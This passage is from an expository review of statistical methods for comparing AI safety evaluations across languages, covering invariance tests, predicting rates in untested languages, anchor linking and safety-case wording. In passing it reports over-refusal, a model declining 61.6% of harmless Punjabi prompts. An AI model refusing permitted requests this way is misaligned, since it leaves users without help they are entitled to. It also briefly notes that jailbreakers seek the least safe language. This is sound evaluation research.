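Much of the dispute over whether invariance is needed can be resolved by stating the purpose of the comparison. For example, a regulator may want to know how often Swahili speakers get harmful answers to 315 specified requests. It can give the requests to the model, have someone judge the answers accurately, and count the harmful ones. This works whether the requests reflect one trait, several or none, and it doesn't require estimates of item discrimination or difficulty. Robitzsch and Lüdtke are right that invariance is not a prerequisite for this kind of comparison.

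The result is also more precise than an estimate for harmful requests in general. If the model gives ten answers to each request and 12% of all answers are harmful, the standard error is at most 0.6 percentage points when only these requests matter. If the requests are a random sample from a much larger class, the standard error can be as high as 1.8 points, and more answers to the same requests would barely reduce it.

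A comparison with English still needs comparable requests. A researcher can use the same requests in both languages, in which case the translations must preserve what the user is asking for. Or the researcher can use the requests that speakers of each language typically make, which answers a different question.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of fraud requests and 2% of weapons requests in both Swahili and English. If half of the harmful requests in Swahili are about fraud, but only a fifth of those in English, and the rest are about weapons, the overall rates are 6.0% in Swahili and 3.6% in English. Swahili speakers do get harmful answers to a larger share of their harmful requests, but this doesn't show that the model treats the same request differently in Swahili.

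The judge also has to be unbiased, or researchers have to correct its errors separately in each language. Dropping the latent trait doesn't help with this. The comparison then relies on translators and annotators instead of the statistical model, and DIF tests are still useful for deciding which prompts they should check first.

Equal harmful-response rates can mislead a developer who wants to know whether safety training has carried over to Swahili, because that question is about the model's disposition to refuse. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts in both languages, but misunderstands 40% of the Swahili prompts and answers all of those harmlessly. Among the Swahili prompts it understands, 8.3% of its answers are harmful (5% / 0.6). If the next version understood every prompt and had the same disposition to refuse, its harmful-response rate in Swahili could rise from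 5% to about 8%.

Here the developer does need to know whether the prompts work the same way in both languages. In the example with ten prompts, a developer who looked only at the 4.5-point gap might add general safety training in Swahili. The shifts in individual prompts would point to mobile-money fraud instead, and a Swahili speaker could check whether the model or the translation caused them.

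## From tested languages to untested ones

Testing invariance requires comparing answers across languages, so nobody can test it in a language where no model has answered any prompts. Suppose a developer has tested ten languages, found that every prompt works the same way in all of them, and wants to make a claim about Yoruba, which it has not tested. The existing data cannot confirm or rule out that the prompts work the same way in Yoruba.

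The ten results make invariance in Yoruba more plausible only if Yoruba resembles the tested languages in the relevant ways. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. Here it means that, before seeing any Yoruba answers, the developer has no reason to expect them to differ in a particular direction from the answers in the tested languages.

Muthén and Asparouhov (2018), in *Recent Methods for the Study of Measurement Invariance With Many Groups*, contrast alignment, which treats the groups as fixed and so describes only the groups in the data, with a two-level model that treats them as random draws from a larger population. *Approximate measurement invariance in cross-classified rater-mediated assessments* explains that, when the random model is applied to international surveys, each item has an average difficulty across countries and each country deviates from it by its own amount.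 An analyst who accepts this model can use the spread of the deviations to estimate how far an item's difficulty is likely to shift in a new country.

Exchangeability is hard to defend for languages because researchers tend to test the ones they can find translators for. In the exam questions that Dhar and colleagues analysed, for example, the DIF rate was 69% in Swahili but averaged 24% in the other five languages, so that average would have been a poor guide to Swahili.

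### Predicting scores from features of a language

A weaker assumption is that languages are exchangeable once we allow for known differences, such as how much web text each has. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested this with school mathematics in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They wrote 100 question templates in 15 languages and filled each with 20 sets of names and numbers. They then predicted accuracy from the model's size, whether it reasons before answering, the amount of web text in the language and the language's grammatical distance from English.

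Each language was held out in turn, and each model's accuracy in it was predicted twice, first using no results from that language and then using results from a few templates in it.

| Templates tested in the new language | Average error for one model, in points | Average error for the mean of all models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
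| 20 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With no data from the language, the prediction error for a single model was 39% lower than when the model's average accuracy in other languages was used as the prediction. Adding data from one or two templates in the language made the predictions worse, probably because they then depended too much on whether those templates happened to be easy in that language. Adding data from ten templates clearly improved the predictions.

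The predictions were much better for languages than for particular models. Features of the languages explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how individual models scored in each language. Apertus-70B, for example, scored 23% in English, although the prediction based on its size and the language was 75%. Enevoldsen and colleagues set the unexplained terms for a new language to zero because they "can't be known" without testing it.

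Refusals are probably harder than arithmetic scores to predict from the amount of web text in a language. More web text helps a model with arithmetic, but the Grok and DeepSeek models in Zhang and colleagues' data were least safe in English, which has the most web text. A model can also behave unusually in a particular language. In *IndicSafe*, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts, while the Qwen and Llama models refused around 22 to 33% in most languages.

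Knowing which languages a model was trained on isn't enough to predict how safely it will behave in an untested one. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts and gave few harmful answers in all three languages. Aya 101 understood Yoruba poorly even though its developers had deliberately trained it on the language.

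### The held-out-language result

Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of prediction for safety, also holding out one language at a time. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer was predicted to be more likely safe than a randomly chosen harmful one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Basis of the prediction | AUC in the held-out language |
|---|---|
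| Safe rate of the language | 0.500 |
| Safe rate of each AI model in the language | 0.500 |
| Safe rate of each prompt in the language | 0.500 |
| Safe rate of each AI model over the other languages | 0.701 |
| Statistical model without prompt-specific shifts (τ) | 0.875 |
| Full statistical model | 0.875 |

The three methods that scored 0.500 need answers in the held-out language. Without any, they give every answer the same probability, so 0.500 was the only score they could get. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present the contrast between 0.875 and 0.500 as a key advantage of their approach.

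A fairer baseline would be each prompt's average safe rate in the other nine languages, which isn't among the seven predictors compared. It might do nearly as well, because knowing which prompt is being answered helps far more than knowing which model is answering. When Zhang and colleagues hid random answers instead of a whole language, a table of safe rates by prompt and language scored 0.894, while the AI model's overall safe rate scored 0.701.

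To predict answers in an unseen language, the statistical model needs values for that language's general difficulty (γ), each AI model's change in caution (δ) and each prompt's own shift (τ). Zhang and colleagues took the trait and difficulty estimates from the other languages, but Appendix O doesn't specify these three values. Zero is the obvious choice, and it would explain why τ made no difference to the score. But the fitted model defines all three as zero for English, so if they used zeros, they were predicting that every new language would behave exactly like English.

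That prediction can be badly wrong even when the AUC is high, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. For example, an unseen language could have three equally large groups of prompts, with the true odds of a harmful answer three times the predicted odds in each.

| Prompts | Predicted harmful-response rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2% | 6% |
| Medium risk | 5% | 14% |
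| High risk | 20% | 43% |
| All | 9% | 21% |

The predictions are in the right order, so the AUC is the same as if every prediction had been perfect, but the predicted harmful-response rate is less than half the true rate. A developer would most want to know about this kind of uniform shift in a new language.

Zhang and colleagues compared predicted with observed rates, but only after fitting the statistical model to answers from every language. Even then, the predictions from the version without τ were systematically off. Estimating τ requires data from the language in question, so the full version has no advantage in a language without data.

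The AUC of 0.875 is better evidence that the ranking of prompts by risk carries over to another language. Prompts that draw harmful answers in nine languages tend to do so in the tenth, although the AUC varied from 0.765 to 0.910 by language. A developer could reasonably use such predictions to decide which prompts to translate first, but not to state a harmful-response rate for Yoruba.

### Linking a new language with forty prompts

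A developer who wants to know the rate of safe answers in a new language has to collect some answers in that language. Anchor prompts make a small test more informative, because their difficulty is already known from other languages. Suppose translators put the 40 MultiJail anchors into Yoruba, 16 AI models answer each prompt once, and 80% of the 640 answers are safe.

If the prompts have a discrimination of 1, each answer provides 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 units of information. Chance in the answers then gives the language's overall shift a standard error of

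1 / √(640 × 0.16) = 0.10

in log-odds. AI models also differ in how much caution they gain or lose in a new language. Zhang and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.38 for these changes, so an average over 16 models has a further error of 0.38 / √16 = 0.095. Together the two come to √(0.10² + 0.095²) = 0.14.

With a test of only 640 answers, the range for a model expected to answer safely 90% of the time is 87% to 92%, or two standard errors in each direction.

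This is the optimistic case. The 0.38 is on the trait scale, and a prompt's discrimination (2.72 on average in MultiJail) multiplies the effect of that 0.38 on the answers. The anchors may also shift in Yoruba, even if they were stable in the other languages. If they shift as much as ordinary MultiJail prompts, the average of all 40 anchors has an extra standard error of 0.16 on the trait scale.

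| Discrimination | Anchors in the new language | Standard error in log-odds | Range around a harmful-response rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | 0.14 | 8% to 13% |
| 2.72 | Unchanged | 0.28 | 6% to 16% |
| 2.72 | Shift like ordinary prompts | 0.51 | 4% to 24% |

The assumption that the anchor prompts keep the same difficulty across languages therefore matters more than the number of answers. Researchers can partly check it with the same data by looking for anchors that became harder or easier relative to the others. With one answer from each of 16 models, the estimated shift for a single prompt has a standard error of about 0.6 in log-odds, so only very large shifts would be detectable. Ten answers per model would reduce the standard error to about 0.2, but the check would still not detect a shift common to all 40 anchors.

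The calculation makes several other assumptions:

- The same trait explains refusals in Yoruba, and the anchors discriminate between models as sharply there as elsewhere.
- The 16 models are independent.
- The remaining prompts don't shift relative to the anchors on average. In the tested languages, 59% of the estimated shifts were towards greater difficulty, so a rate predicted from anchors alone may be too optimistic.
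- The judge is as accurate in Yoruba as in the languages used to set the scale.

The last assumption can easily fail. *AfriGuard* measured refusals in ten African languages with two automatic evaluators. An existing evaluator gave low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the languages, while a new one built for the study gave higher rates. The existing evaluator had no special training in African languages and could process only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of a text, so it may have missed refusals in longer answers.

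### Testing the language directly

The linking calculation estimates how models in general respond to Yoruba. A developer usually wants to know about one model, and testing it directly is often simpler. *SomaliBench Eval* compared each model's refusal rates on 100 prompts in matched English and Somali versions. It used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts a model refused in one language but not the other. This design needs no anchors or common scale, but the translations and the judge still have to be sound.

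If a model answers 90 of 100 prompts safely, the 95% interval for its harmful-response rate runs from about 6% to 17%. That is about as precise as the linked estimate with a discrimination of 2.72, and it doesn't depend on how the prompts worked in other languages. Even for a model that refused all 100 prompts, *SomaliBench Eval* reported an interval from 96% to 100% for the refusal rate.

Linking is more useful when a study has many models, or when the languages have local prompts and share only a small set. With one model and one new language, its main advantage is that 40 prompts are cheaper to translate and check than 100.

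### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer who includes multilingual results in a safety case has to word the claims to match the evidence. The levels of invariance suggest the following limits on those claims.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
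| No test in the language | "We have not tested the system in Yoruba." | Any rate for Yoruba, or "safe in all languages" |
| Same structure in each tested language | "One trait explains refusals in each language, so we rank models within each." | Any comparison of scores between languages |
| Equal discrimination as well | "Our new model improves on the old one by more in English than in Swahili." | "The new model is as cautious in Swahili as in English." |
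| Equal difficulty as well, with translations and judge checked | "The model is less inclined to decline these requests in Swahili than in English." | The same statement about Yoruba |
| New language linked by anchors | "If the anchors work in Yoruba as they do elsewhere, we estimate a harmful-response rate of 10%, with a range from 6% to 16%." | The estimate without its condition and range |

The improvement in the third row is a difference on the trait scale, since a difference in percentage points could vary between languages merely because one language's scores are closer to the ceiling.

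A developer can report a plain rate for a fixed set of requests without establishing any of these levels. The table applies when the developer compares that rate with the English rate as a sign of the model's caution, or uses it to infer something about another language.

### Current guidance

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published an advisory brief titled *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks). According to the brief, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

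The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting how much raters disagreed and separating results by language, type of harm and method of attack instead of combining them into one score. Developers should validate model judges in each language before relying on them. They should also test the underlying model and the finished product separately, because a failure may come from the model or from the filters around it.

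Since nobody can test every language in depth, the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers. Developers would evaluate high-priority languages fully, give others basic coverage, and set a minimum safety standard for languages with few resources. They would rank languages by number of speakers, available data, variety of language families and scripts, and where attackers are active.

For jailbreaks, it recommends broader coverage because attackers can use any language. An average over the tested languages is the wrong figure here, since an attacker will look for the least safe language. Even if 30 languages were exchangeable and a developer had tested ten, the chance that the least safe of the 30 was untested would be 20 in 30.

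The brief does not recommend testing for invariance or differential item functioning. It cites Zhang and colleagues only as evidence that safety can degrade outside English, although English had the highest harmful-response rate of all ten languages in their data. The Frontier Model Forum also favours prompts that native speakers write from scratch over translated ones, but a test made only of such prompts would have no matched items for comparing languages.

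Government bodies have given similar advice. In the joint testing exercise, Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, trying different judges and judge instructions, giving annotators clearer rules and repeating the tests. Their list of methodological lessons doesn't include an invariance test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages.

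Psychology has stricter rules than AI. The International Test Commission's guidelines allow comparisons between cultures only at the level of equivalence that the data support. In AI, calls for similar rules come from individual research teams. Dhar and colleagues want benchmark users to check each translated item before reusing a test in another language, and Zhang and colleagues propose their method as a standard quality check.

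Such checks would be difficult to apply to the most dangerous capabilities. An invariance test requires answers to the same prompts from many AI models, but the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep high-risk prompts private, and a developer working alone may have only a few models of its own to test. The Forum's brief also describes a growing need for shared tests with controlled access, which could let several developers' models answer the same prompts without making the prompts public.
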